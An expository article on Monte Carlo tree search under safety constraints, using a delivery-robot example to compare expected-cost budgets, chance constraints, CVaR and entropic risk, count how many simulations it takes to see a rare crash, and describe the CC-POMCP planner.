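# Monte Carlo tree search under safety constraints and risk aversion, with a limited number of simulations

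## What does a tree search planner do, and what safety limits can it be given?

Monte Carlo tree search is a method for choosing actions under uncertainty. A program uses a model of its surroundings to simulate many possible futures from the present state, and normally takes the action with the best average outcome. The method became famous through programs that play Go and chess, and engineers also use it for scheduling and for steering vehicles. Because an average can hide a rare disaster, researchers have built versions that keep an expected penalty below a set limit, hold down the probability of failure, or give bad outcomes more weight. All of these versions run a limited number of simulations, n, per decision, so a disaster that occurs once in a thousand runs may not appear in any of the n simulations.

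### The decision problem and the simulator

The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step and, for every state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy π assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to each state. *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition, in which the policy can depend on the whole history so far. The horizon H is the number of steps over which rewards and costs count.

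A delivery robot must choose between two roads. The short road gives a reward of 10 but leads to a crash with probability p = 0.001. The long road gives a reward of 8 and is safe. A crash has a cost of 1, counted separately from the reward, so the robot receives 10 on the short road even if it crashes. The robot makes one decision, so the horizon is H = 1.

For most real tasks nobody can write out the table of probabilities, so planners use a simulator, or generative model, instead. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) describes it as a "black box" that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and one randomly drawn next state. In a task with safety limits, it also returns a cost. A simulator provides less information than the table but more than a single stretch of real experience, because the planner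 can go back to any state and try again. A thousand calls on the short road produce one crash on average, but the planner is never given the probability of 0.001 and can only estimate it by counting crashes.

### One round of search

Kearns and colleagues' planner called the simulator equally often for every action at every point of its lookahead tree, however poor the action. In 2006, Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed sampling selectively in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*. They treated the choice of action at each state in the tree as a choice among slot machines with unknown average payouts, and used a rule from the mathematics of that problem to decide which machine to play next. The resulting algorithm, UCT ("upper confidence bounds applied to trees"), is still the standard.

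Each simulation passes through four phases. The first is selection. Starting at the root, which stands for the present state, the search moves down the tree, and at each state s it picks the action a that maximises

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here Q̂(s,a) is the average total reward of the earlier simulations that took a in s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, N(s,a) is the number of times a was tried there, and c sets the strength of the second term, a bonus for actions tried less often. *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* (2026) gives √2 as the theoretical default for c when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With the robot's rewards scaled to that range, the short road is worth 1 and the long road 0.8. After 80 simulations on the short road and 20 on the long, the short road scores 1 + 0.34 = 1.34 and the long road 0.8 + 0.68 = 1.48,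 so the next simulation takes the long road despite its lower average.

When selection reaches a state with untried successors, the search adds one of them to the tree (expansion). A fast default policy, often one that picks actions at random, then plays the run out to the horizon. This is the rollout phase, though "rollout" can also mean the whole simulated run. Some planners replace this phase with a trained network's estimate of how the run would end. Finally, the search passes the total reward back along the path and updates the visit count and average reward of each node on it (backup). Because the same action can lead to different states, the tree alternates between decision nodes, where the planner chooses an action, and chance nodes, where the simulator samples the next state.

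The resulting tree is more detailed where rewards are high, as *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) notes. The search still tries actions that look poor. Kocsis and Szepesvári showed that the number of tries for each action grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of simulations, which is slow. The search will visit a hazard many times if it is on a high-reward branch, as the robot's is, but may hardly sample one on a branch that looks mediocre.

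After n simulations, the planner plays the root action with the best average. It then observes the real next state, makes it the new root and searches again. This replanning is one of the method's strengths, since each search only has to be good for the agent's current state. It also complicates safety, because a limit usually covers the whole run up to H, while each search chooses only the next action. The planner therefore has to carry the unused part of the limit from one search to the next.

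Ordinary search compares the average rewards, 10 and 8, and sends the robot down the short road, whatever n is, because the crash is recorded as a separate cost that the averages leave out. Subtracting the cost from the reward barely helps, since the short road then averages 9.999. The long road would have the higher average only if the operator set the penalty for a crash above 2,000 units of reward. That may be the right penalty, but few operators could say so in advance, which is one reason to state the safety requirement separately.

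### Budgets and chance constraints

The most common requirement is a budget for expected cost. A constrained Markov decision process is an ordinary one with a cost c added to each step and a budget B for the total:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c_t\Big] \le B$$

The robot's short road has an expected cost of 0.001. With a budget of B = 0.001, the robot may take it every time, and with B = 0 it may never take it. For budgets in between, the best policy chooses at random. At B = 0.0005, the robot takes the short road with probability one half, which earns it 9 on average and makes its expected cost equal to the budget. Kurečka and colleagues point out that optimal behaviour under such a budget can require randomising, which is never necessary in an ordinary Markov decision process.

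The budget forbids policies whose average cost is too high, but it permits any individual disaster that is rare enough. A crash of cost 1 with probability 0.001 counts the same as a scratch of cost 0.001 that is certain to happen. The risk counts even if the harm never occurs. In an example from Kurečka and colleagues, a 50/50 gamble that incurs cost C if lost adds at least C/2 to the policy's expected cost, even when the gamble is won. The formulation is attractive largely for mathematical reasons. As Wachi, Shen and Sui note in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), expected cost has the same structure as expected reward, so an algorithm can combine the two into one figure, reward minus λ times cost, where λ is the reward the planner gives up to avoid one unit of cost.

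A chance constraint limits how often things go wrong and ignores by how much. The designer marks some states as failures and requires

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(\text{failure at any step up to } H) \le \varphi$$

Collision avoidance is the natural use for a chance constraint. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, they compare the chance constraint with the expected-cost constraint and stress that the two are not equivalent. On the robot's single trip, the expected cost equals the probability of a crash, because a crash costs exactly 1 and can happen only once. But if a crash left the robot lying in the road for 20 steps, at a cost of 1 per step, the expected cost would rise to 0.02 while the probability of failure stayed at 0.001. A limit of φ = 0.01 on the probability of failure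 would then permit the short road on every trip, while a limit of B = 0.01 on the expected cost would not. The chance constraint doesn't account for how bad a failure is, so a bumped kerb counts as much as a wrecked robot if both are marked as failures.

The horizon H matters here as much as φ. If H covers a thousand trips and the robot is repaired after each crash, always taking the short road gives it a 63% chance of crashing at least once.

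The probability of entering a failure state at least once is at most the expected number of steps spent in failure states. A planner that keeps that expected number below φ therefore also satisfies the chance constraint, but it rejects some policies that were safe enough, as in the stranded robot example. Wachi and colleagues report that solving the chance-constrained problem directly is hard, so most work uses an indirect approach like this one or adds simplifying assumptions.

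### CVaR and entropic risk

Neither requirement so far changes what "best" means among the policies that remain. A different approach replaces the average itself. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Values*, illustrate the need with two actions: one always returns 5, the other returns 10 or 0 with equal probability. Their means are equal, and a search that stores only means cannot tell them apart. Conditional value at risk, CVaR, can. It is the average of the worst fraction τ of outcomes:

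$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(X) = \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^\tau F_X^{-1}(u)\,du$$

where F_X⁻¹(u) is the outcome that stands at fraction u when all outcomes are lined up from worst to best. For the sure action CVaR is 5 at every τ, while for the gamble it is 0 at any τ up to one half. At τ = 1 the measure is simply the mean.

Applying CVaR to the robot requires putting crashes and payment on a single scale, so suppose a crash subtracts 1,000 units of reward. The short road then returns 10 on almost every trip and −990 once in a thousand trips. Its mean is 9, still above the long road's 8. But among the worst 5% of trips, one in fifty is a crash, so the average return is −10. A planner that maximises CVaR at τ = 0.05 therefore takes the long road, as does any planner with τ below one half. This works only if the crash penalty is roughly right. If a crash subtracted only 1 unit, the short road's worst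 return would be 9, still better than the long road's 8, and the planner would take the short road at every τ. In tasks with several steps, one must also decide whether to apply CVaR once to the total outcome (static) or afresh at every step (nested).

Entropic risk looks at the whole distribution and weights losses exponentially. For a random loss Z, Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, define it as

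$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(Z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta Z}\big]$$

and the planner minimises it. As β approaches zero the measure approaches the expected loss; as β grows, the largest losses dominate. Count the robot's rewards as negative losses, with a crash still at 1,000. The long road has entropic risk −8 whatever β is. At β = 0.001 the short road comes to about −8.3, which is lower, so the robot takes it. At β = 0.01 it comes to about 304. The switch happens near β = 0.00126, a number that would mean nothing to someone operating the robot. It also depends on the units of reward, which τ does not.

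Budgets and chance constraints limit which policies the planner may choose, and the planner maximises reward among those. CVaR and entropic risk usually leave the set of policies unchanged and change the quantity being maximised, so a large enough reward can still outweigh a danger. If the reward for the short road rises from 10 to 30, the planner with τ = 0.05 switches to it, because the worst 5% of trips now average 10 against the long road's 8, although a crash is no less likely than before. Under B = 0.0005, the robot can take the short road at most half the time, however high the reward. But if every road is dangerous, a constraint may leave no permitted policy, and the planner needs a rule for that case, whereas a risk measure always ranks the available options.

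A designer can also put a risk measure into the constraint. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) maximises reward subject to a limit on the CVaR of total cost, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the same kind of constraint for investment portfolios and robot trajectories. For costs, the worst outcomes are the highest ones. The costliest 5% of trips on the short road have an average cost of 0.02, so a CVaR limit of 0.01 rules out always taking it. An expected-cost budget of 0.01 would allow it, because the average cost over all trips is well below 0.01.

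### Promises with and without a number

All these criteria depend on p, which the simulator does not reveal. Kearns and colleagues observed that a small sample may describe the distribution of next states very badly and still give a good estimate of an expectation, which was all they needed. A small sample is less reliable for checking a safety limit. If a planner simulates a hundred trips on the short road and none ends in a crash, it gets the road's average pay exactly right but estimates the crash probability as zero.

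Two kinds of theorem address how far such estimates can be trusted. An asymptotic guarantee describes what happens as n grows without limit, but doesn't specify how many simulations are enough. For example, Kocsis and Szepesvári's main theorem shows that the probability that UCT picks a wrong action at the root tends to zero as simulations accumulate. A finite-sample guarantee gives a number of simulations after which the answer is within a stated error, except with a stated probability δ. Kearns and colleagues came close to this ideal with a formula for how much sampling makes their planner's average performance near-optimal, regardless of the number of states. But for two actions, rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.9 (each step counts for 90% of the one before) and a tolerated error of a tenth of the largest possible value, the formula requires more than 10^800 simulator calls.

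Many results fall between the two kinds. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found the 2006 proof incomplete. It relied on averages inside the tree settling as fast as averages of independent draws, but each node's results depend on values still being estimated below it. They repaired the argument with a larger bonus, proportional to N(s)^{1/4}/N(s,a)^{1/2}, and proved that the error in the root's value shrinks like n^{−1/2}, where n is the number of simulations, apart from a remainder due to the estimates at the leaves. Cömer, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions*, extended the analysis to actions with random results, which any task with a chance of crashing requires. At a rate of this kind, four times as many simulations halve the bound, but the rate alone doesn't determine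 how large the bound is. Cömer and colleagues say that one can calculate a sufficient n given an estimate of the gap between the best action and the second best, but that gap is among the things the search is meant to estimate.

The unstated constants can be large enough to make a correct statement about the limit useless in practice. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) studies a chain of 25 choices with the best reward at the far end and smaller rewards for leaving early, which decline steadily along the chain. With a bonus of the same form as the repaired one, tree search needs more than 10^100 simulations before it first reaches the best reward, while searching the whole tree level by level would take about 34 million steps. The chain is contrived to be hard and contains no randomness or hazards.

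Practical budgets are much smaller. *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* deals with searches of tens to hundreds of evaluations, which it places far below the range in which UCT's convergence guarantees hold. With so few simulations, the usefulness of any of the four safety criteria depends on how many simulations it takes for a rare catastrophe, such as the robot's crash, to appear in the search, and on which guarantees hold at the n that planners actually use rather than only in the limit.

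## How many simulations pass before a rare catastrophe is seen at all?

A simulation that takes the robot's short road ends in a crash with probability p and in a clean trip with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so m such simulations are all clean with probability (1 − p)^m, and the chance that at least one of them crashes is

$$1-(1-p)^m$$

Only simulations that try the dangerous action count towards m, so m is never more than n and usually less. For a 95% chance of seeing the catastrophe, m must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). This is close to 3/p when p is small, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. The last column of the table uses 387 simulations, the average per decision that Kurečka and colleagues report for their planner on a task of driving through Manhattan.

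| Hazard probability p | m for a 50% chance of a sighting | m for 95% | m for 99% | Chance of a sighting in 387 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 | 459 | 98% |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 32% |
| 0.0001 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 3.8% |
| 0.000001 | 693,147 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 0.04% |

So 387 simulations are plenty for a hazard of one in a hundred but too few for the robot's one in a thousand. The 32% is an upper bound, since it assumes that every simulation takes the short road.

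A thousand simulations of a one-in-a-thousand crash still miss it 37% of the time, and two thousand miss it 13.5% of the time. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) derive the general rule that if a catastrophe has a small probability p per run, c/p runs will all miss it with probability close to e^(−c). Their appendix wrongly puts this figure above 50% for 2/p runs. They also trained agents to keep a simulated humanoid standing, using fewer than 300,000 episodes, and the median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, which is more than all of training used.

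### Seeing, ruling out and estimating

Seeing one crash in the search takes about 3/p simulations and shows that a crash is possible. That is enough for some purposes. If the budget is B = 0, for example, any chance of a crash exceeds it.

Under a chance constraint, the planner has to establish that the failure rate is below φ, usually from simulations that contain no failures. If the true rate were φ or higher, m clean runs would occur with probability at most (1 − φ)^m. Once m reaches about ln(1/δ)/φ, that probability is below δ, so the planner can reject such a rate with at most a δ chance of error. For δ = 0.05, this takes about 3/φ clean runs. Equivalently, m clean runs put a 95% upper limit of about 3/m on the failure rate. This is the rule of three, which drug regulators require for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings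 of investigating safety signals*. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact limit, 1 − δ^(1/m), for small clinical studies. After 387 clean trips, this limit is 0.77%, nearly eight times the short road's true crash rate.

A safe action can fail such a test. Suppose the limit φ is 0.001 and the road's true crash rate is half that. The planner needs 2,995 clean trips in a row, which happens only 22% of the time. For the road to pass 95% of the time, its crash rate would have to be almost sixty times lower than the limit. The number of simulations needed also rises with the number of actions tested. To check 20 actions and be 95% sure that it accepts no unsafe ones, the planner must divide δ by 20, which raises the requirement from 2,995 clean simulations per action to 5,989, or about 120,000 in all.

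Under an expected-cost budget, the best policy often depends on p itself. With B = 0.0005, it takes the short road with probability B/p, which is one half. If the planner's estimate of p is 20% too low, it takes the short road 62.5% of the time and exceeds the budget by a quarter. Among m simulations there are about pm crashes, with a standard deviation of about √(pm), so the relative error at 95% confidence is about 1.96/√(pm). To get this down to 0.2, the planner has to see about 96 crashes, which takes about 96/p simulations, or 96,000 for the robot. That is roughly 250 times the Manhattan budget, and halving the error would quadruple the number of simulations. Estimating p to within a factor of three takes only around 5/p simulations, by the same kind of calculation. For the humanoid, that crude estimate took Uesato and colleagues 510,000 episodes of random testing.

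A planner often needs to know only which of two actions is safer, but that is hard too. If two roads have crash probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002 and each gets 193 simulations, no crash occurs on either road in 56% of searches. Crashes occur only on the worse road in 26%, on both roads in 6%, and only on the better road in 12%, which makes the safer road look more dangerous. Uesato and colleagues had the same difficulty when they used random testing to look for the most reliable of 50 humanoid agents. After 500,000 episodes, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so the data could not rank those 36.

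Including the crash as a penalty in the reward does not avoid these sample requirements. In the sparse sampling planner of Kearns and colleagues, the number of samples per action grows with the square of the largest possible magnitude of the total reward, for a fixed tolerated error. The robot's ordinary rewards go up to 10. With a crash penalty of 1,000, the worst outcome is −990, and the required number of samples rises by a factor of 9,801, before logarithmic terms, at every level of the lookahead tree. The formula depends on the size of the worst outcome but not on its probability p, so the number of samples must be large enough for the worst-case p.

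### Two simulators that return the same data

A short argument shows that even a cleverer planner needs at least 3/p simulations if it learns about the world only by sampling.

Let simulator A be the robot's, in which the short road crashes with probability p. Let simulator B be identical except that the short road never crashes. Now run the same planner on both, with the same random numbers throughout. For each call to the short road, draw a number u between 0 and 1. Simulator A returns a crash if u is below p, while B ignores u and returns a clean trip. Before any data arrive, the planner makes the same first call in both runs. If the answers match, it makes the same second call, and so on. The runs can separate only at a crash. If the planner calls the short road at most m times, the probability that no crash occurs is at least (1 − p)^m, and in that case the planner has received identical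 data and returns the same action. Since u has no influence on what happens in B, it follows that

$$\mathbb{P}_A(\text{short road}) \;\ge\; (1-p)^m\;\mathbb{P}_B(\text{short road})$$

With p = 0.001 and m = 387, the factor is 0.679. A planner that takes the short road 95% of the time when it is safe must therefore take it at least 64% of the time when it is unsafe. To be wrong at most 5% of the time in each world, the planner needs an m of at least 2,943, slightly below the 2,995 in the table.

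The argument does not depend on the planner's objective. The long road is right in A and the short road is right in B under a budget of zero, under a chance constraint with φ = 0.0005, and, with a crash penalty of 1,000, under CVaR at τ = 0.05 or entropic risk at β = 0.01. A better selection rule can bring m closer to n, but it cannot change the formula (1 − p)^m. The same reasoning applies to the severity of a crash. If two simulators crash equally often but the penalty is 1 in one and 1,000 in the other, the planner's data are the same in both until the first crash.

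Published lower bounds have the same form. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, Deng, Khan and Zou (2025) study planners that can call a simulator from any state. When the goal is to maximize the worst possible total reward, they prove that any algorithm needs, in general, about SA/p_min calls, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and p_min is the smallest non-zero transition probability. Their own algorithm matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. The number of calls scales as 1/p_min because this objective depends only on which next states are possible, so seeing each of them once is enough.

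For nested CVaR, where frequencies matter as well, Deng and colleagues prove a lower bound of

$$\frac{(1-\gamma\tau)\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\tau\,\varepsilon^2}$$

again up to logarithms, with γ the discount factor and ε the tolerated error. For small τ this grows like 1/τ, so a planner that narrows its attention from the worst 5% of outcomes to the worst 0.5% needs about ten times as many calls in the hardest cases. Their algorithm's own requirement grows like 1/τ², which leaves a gap for small τ.

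### Ways around the argument

This result holds only if the planner starts with no information about p and samples crashes at their natural rate.

The simplest solution is to give the planner the true probabilities. If the simulator's author can supply the transition table, the planner reads p = 0.001 the first time it considers the short road. Kurečka and colleagues' planner uses true probabilities where it has them and counts where it does not. The bound applies only where it uses counts.

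Prior knowledge is of limited help. Trinh and colleagues built two planners that treat unseen outcomes differently. CATSO records returns on a fixed grid of values and starts every value with a count of one, so an outcome that has never occurred keeps some weight. On a grid of 51 values, its weight after 387 simulations is 1/438, more than double the robot's true crash probability. PATSO stores only the returns it has sampled, so an unseen crash has no weight. But CATSO gives every action the same starting counts, which makes all little-sampled actions look risky, including the long road, without singling out the short road. To single it out, the planner needs a prior that specifies which actions are suspect. Even an informative prior does not let the planner distinguish A from B. It only determines whether the planner will mistakenly avoid a safe road in B or take a dangerous one in A.

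The third option is to make crashes more frequent in the simulator. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) consider events that occur with a small probability whatever the agent does, such as a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. They argue that at the natural rate, a learner may see too few of these events to estimate values accurately. They assume that the true probability is known and that the simulator allows the event's rate to be set. They raise that rate, then correct for the change by importance sampling. If the robot's crash rate were raised to 0.1, 29 trips would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. A planner that can only call an ordinary simulator can't use this method, because it can't set the rate.

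When a catastrophe is rare only because several more likely events must happen in a row, a planner can learn about it one step at a time. Suppose a crash requires three successive slips, each with probability 0.1, so that the crash has probability 0.001. Estimating that probability to within 20% from complete runs takes 96,000 runs. Estimating each slip separately and multiplying the results takes about 2,600 simulator calls per slip, or 7,800 altogether. Temporal difference learning also works step by step, estimating the value of a state from the estimates for the states that follow it. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* proves that, on rare events, one version of this method needs far less simulation than averaging complete runs to reach a given relative accuracy. The two-simulator bound still holds, because its p is the probability of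 a single transition, here 0.1. Standard UCT doesn't benefit from the chain, because it averages complete runs. The robot's crash happens in one step, so learning step by step doesn't help there.

### How the tree spreads its simulations

So far m has been close to n, because the robot makes one decision between two roads. In a deeper tree, most simulations never reach the hazardous action. If there are four actions at each step and the search picks among them at random, a particular sequence of five actions gets, on average, one simulation in 4^5 = 1,024. If the last of those actions causes a catastrophe with probability 0.001, a 95% chance of seeing it requires about 3.07 million simulations instead of 2,995. With 387 simulations, the search has a 31% chance of completing the sequence at least once and about a one in 2,600 chance of seeing the catastrophe. If outcomes are also random, and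 each of the first four actions leads towards the hazard only half the time, the share of simulations that reach the hazardous action drops to one in 16,384.

*Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a lower bound on the number of runs needed by a learner that must start every run from the beginning, as a tree search normally does. For nested CVaR, the bound in some problems grows in inverse proportion to the probability of reaching the hardest-to-reach state. In a second family of problems, where that probability is smaller, it grows like 1/τ^(H−1) instead, where τ is the CVaR level and H is the number of steps. With τ = 0.05 and H = 5, this factor is 160,000.

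Deep trees are hard to search even when outcomes are deterministic. Kearns and colleagues hid a single reward at a random leaf of a binary tree of depth H and showed that any planner that only samples needs on the order of 2^H simulator calls to act near-optimally, about a million for H = 20. Avoiding a hidden trap is easier than finding a hidden reward, because the planner only has to check the path it means to follow and can safely leave hazards on other paths undiscovered.

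Worst cases of this kind are a poor guide to how UCT performs in games. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) points out that results about exponential running time do not explain why UCT does well at Go with a limited number of iterations. Early averages in Go evidently carry some information about which moves are good, whereas those for the short road carry none about the crash until a simulation includes one.

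UCT concentrates on sequences that look good rather than choosing at random. When there are very many actions, programmers often narrow the tree further by progressive widening. *Planning Task Shielding* (2026) describes this method, in which the search admits a new action at a state only when the number of visits, raised to some power below one, has caught up with the number of actions already admitted. With a power of one half, 387 visits admit about 20 actions. Each of them gets more simulations than it otherwise would, which makes a hazard on any of them easier to see. But the planner cannot choose a safe action outside the 20.

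### Why UCT corrects one kind of error and not the other

UCT chooses where to sample based on earlier results, so it responds very differently to lucky and unlucky streaks. Suppose the operator subtracts 1,000 for a crash, so that the penalty enters the averages, and sets c = √2 with ordinary rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The short road is then worth 1 without a crash and −99 with one, and the long road is worth 0.8.

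As long as no crash appears, the short road looks better and gets most of the simulations, about 311 out of 387. The chance of seeing a crash is then 27%, not far below the 32% it would be if all 387 simulations took the short road. With more simulations, the short road's share rises further. The search therefore keeps sampling an attractive action with an unseen hazard, and eventually finds the hazard.

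Now suppose the crash comes on the tenth try. The probability of even one crash in the first ten tries is only 1%. The short road's average drops to −9. Its true average is 0.9, higher than the long road's 0.8, so a search that maximises average reward should return to it. But the exploration bonus would first have to make up a difference of 9.8, which for an action with ten tries takes about 10^208 simulations. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, observe that UCT's bonus keeps growing while the search neglects an action, so every node gets infinitely many visits in the limit. That holds here too, but it is of no practical use. If the same crash had come on the 300th try, the average would have dropped only to 0.67, and the search would have returned to the short road after about 2,100 simulations in total.

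A larger c would shorten the wait. Scaling all rewards, including the crash, to the range from 0 to 1 has the same effect, but it shrinks the difference between the two roads from 0.2 to 0.002, and the search then divides its simulations almost evenly between them. Keeping the cost separate from the reward doesn't solve the problem either. One crash in ten tries gives an estimated p of 0.1, which is a hundred times too high. Under a budget of B = 0.0005, the planner would then allow the short road only once in 200 trips instead of every other trip.

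When the search gives the short road too few simulations, the robot errs on the side of caution and loses one unit of average reward per trip. Where every option carries some hazard, the same error can increase the risk. The search abandons a road after a simulated crash and settles on another whose hazard has not shown up yet, which may be more dangerous.

Uneven sampling also makes comparisons based on the rule of three misleading. After a search without crashes, the 311 trips on the short road put a 95% upper limit of 0.96% on its crash rate. The long road, where crashes never happen, has had only 76 trips, so its limit is 3.9%. A planner that compared these limits would judge the dangerous road safer. Drug-safety specialists know that the rule can likewise overstate the frequency of a side effect that nobody has observed. To compare such limits fairly, a planner has to give the safe alternatives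 more simulations than UCT would.

### Fresh samples and fresh exposure

The planner runs n new simulations after each real action, but each action also brings another chance of a real catastrophe. Suppose the robot makes a thousand trips and runs 387 simulations of the short road before each one. It takes the long road if it sees a crash and the short road otherwise, and it discards the tree after each trip. It misses the hazard with probability 0.679 on each trip, so its real risk of crashing is 0.00068 per trip instead of 0.001. Over the thousand trips, the chance of at least one real crash is 49%, compared with 63% for a robot that never searches.

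The result is very different if the planner keeps its counts between trips. After eight trips it has run 3,096 simulations of the short road, and the chance that it has seen a crash is above 95%. If it avoids the short road from the first simulated crash onwards, it makes only about two real trips there on average, and its chance of a real crash is about 0.2%. This works because the robot faces the same choice every day. In a large task the agent may never return to the same state, and then the old counts help only if the planner can recognise similar states.

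When the hazard lies several steps ahead, each replanned search starts closer to it. In the five-action sequence above, with four actions per step chosen at random and 387 simulations per decision, the first search reaches the dangerous action 0.4 times on average. If the agent happens to follow the sequence, the next searches reach it 1.5, 6, 24 and finally 97 times. For p = 0.001, the five searches together have a 12% chance of seeing the catastrophe, and most of that chance comes from the last search, just before the agent takes the dangerous action. By then, the agent may be several steps past the points where it could have taken a safe route.

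## How does tree search keep expected cost within a budget?

With a budget of B = 0.0005, the robot's best policy is to take each road with probability 0.5, which earns an average reward of 9. The best deterministic policy within the budget always takes the long road and earns 8. A planner that can only return a single action therefore loses an average of one unit of reward per trip.

### Why a price of cost does not settle the mixture

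A planner can subtract λ times the cost from the reward and then search as usual. The short road is then worth 10 − 0.001λ and the long road 8. At λ = 2,000, the crash penalty at which the robot's choice flips, both roads and every mixture of them have the same penalized value. The right λ therefore shows which actions to mix, but the planner needs the budget to determine the proportions.

To find the right price, consider the best value a planner can reach at price λ if it gets a refund for the budget:

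$$g(\lambda)=\max_\pi\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{reward}]-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{cost}]-B\big)\Big)$$

For any policy within the budget, the bracket on the right is zero or negative, so g(λ) is never lower than the best permitted reward. For the robot, g falls along 10 − 0.0005λ until λ = 2,000 and then rises along 8 + 0.0005λ. Its minimum is 9, which equals the reward of the best mixture. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018) prove in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* that g is always convex and piecewise linear. A planner can therefore find the minimum by moving downhill, raising λ when the best policy at the current λ has an expected cost above B and lowering λ when that cost is below B.

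With one budget, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, but forbidding that randomisation can greatly reduce the average payoff. In *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*, Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues (2018) ran a robot through a maze of risky tasks, with a limit on the probability of a low total payoff. At a limit of 0.41, the average payoff was 645 with the deterministic version of their planner and 1,167 with the randomised version. On a smaller maze, with a limit of 0.3, the averages were 107 and 696.

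Lee and colleagues used a simpler planner as a baseline, one that searches for reward and blocks any action whose estimated cost exceeds the budget. On a small test problem it settled on the best deterministic policy, which in the robot example would be staying on the long road. On larger problems it did much worse. Early simulations choose actions partly at random and so incur high costs. This pushed the estimated cost of every action over the budget, and the baseline then picked actions at random. On a task with a budget of 1, it incurred costs of about 13 to 16.

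### CC-POMCP: searching with a moving price

Lee and colleagues instead proposed CC-POMCP, a planner that adjusts λ while it builds the tree. They designed it for partially observable problems, in which the agent receives noisy observations and never sees the state. Each node of the tree therefore stands for a history of actions and observations, and each simulation starts from a state drawn from the agent's current belief. The method works the same way when the agent can see the state, as the robot can.

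Each node stores two averages per action, Q̂_R for total reward and Q̂_C for total cost. Selection maximises

$$\hat{Q}_R(s,a)-\lambda\,\hat{Q}_C(s,a)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

After the simulation, the search backs up its reward and cost separately. It then finds the root action a* with the best priced value, leaving out the bonus, and corrects the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda+\alpha_n\big(\hat{Q}_C(\text{root},a^*)-B\big)$$

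Here α_n is the step size at the nth simulation. The planner keeps λ between zero and an upper limit. This limit is the range of possible rewards divided by the margin by which some known policy stays under the budget. For the robot, the rewards span 2 and the long road leaves a margin of 0.0005, so the limit is 4,000.

When time runs out, the planner uses λ to choose among the root actions at random. It first collects every action whose estimated reward minus λ times its estimated cost is within a small margin of the best, because noisy averages are almost never exactly equal. The margin narrows as the actions are visited more often. A small linear program then sets the probabilities of these actions so that the expected cost is as close to the budget as possible. If λ has settled near 2,000 and the cost estimates are right, both roads qualify, and the program gives each a probability of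 one half.

Getting λ to 2,000 is the hard part when simulations are few. Suppose λ starts at zero and the planner has the exact costs. While the short road looks better, each simulation raises λ by 0.0005 times the step size α_n. Reaching 2,000 in 387 simulations would require a constant step size above 10,000. With α_n = 1/n, a common choice that satisfies the usual conditions for convergence, the search would need about e^4,000,000 simulations. An operator can start λ closer to the right value or take much larger steps, but both require a rough idea of that value, which operators found hard to supply in the first place.

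The method works well when the scales are more convenient. Lee and colleagues tested it on Rocksample, in which a rover on a grid collects good rocks and incurs a cost of 1 each time it uses its sensor or takes an action that loses reward. On a version with 3,201 states and a cost budget of 1, CC-POMCP earned a reward of 11.4 at a cost of 0.79. A solver given the full model and ten minutes of computation beforehand earned 12.8 at nearly the same cost. CC-POMCP also stayed within the budget on a version with 7.4 million states, for which that solver produced no result.

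In the video game Pong, the agent incurred a cost for moving its paddle away from the centre. With a budget of 50, its average cost was 49.95 and it won by about 21 points to 3. With a budget of 20, it lost by 20 to 2 and still exceeded the budget, with an average cost of 25.4.

### One price for the whole tree

CC-POMCP sets λ from the cost at the root but uses it at every node, regardless of how much budget would remain there. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (Stocco, Chundi, et al., 2024) argues that this can make the search shortsighted. A high λ keeps the search on cautious branches at every depth, while a low λ leads it into branches that exceed the budget. The search may then rarely explore a plan that takes risks early and is cautious later. The paper's method gives each node its own λ, which starts at the parent's value and is then adjusted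 using an estimate of the budget remaining at that node.

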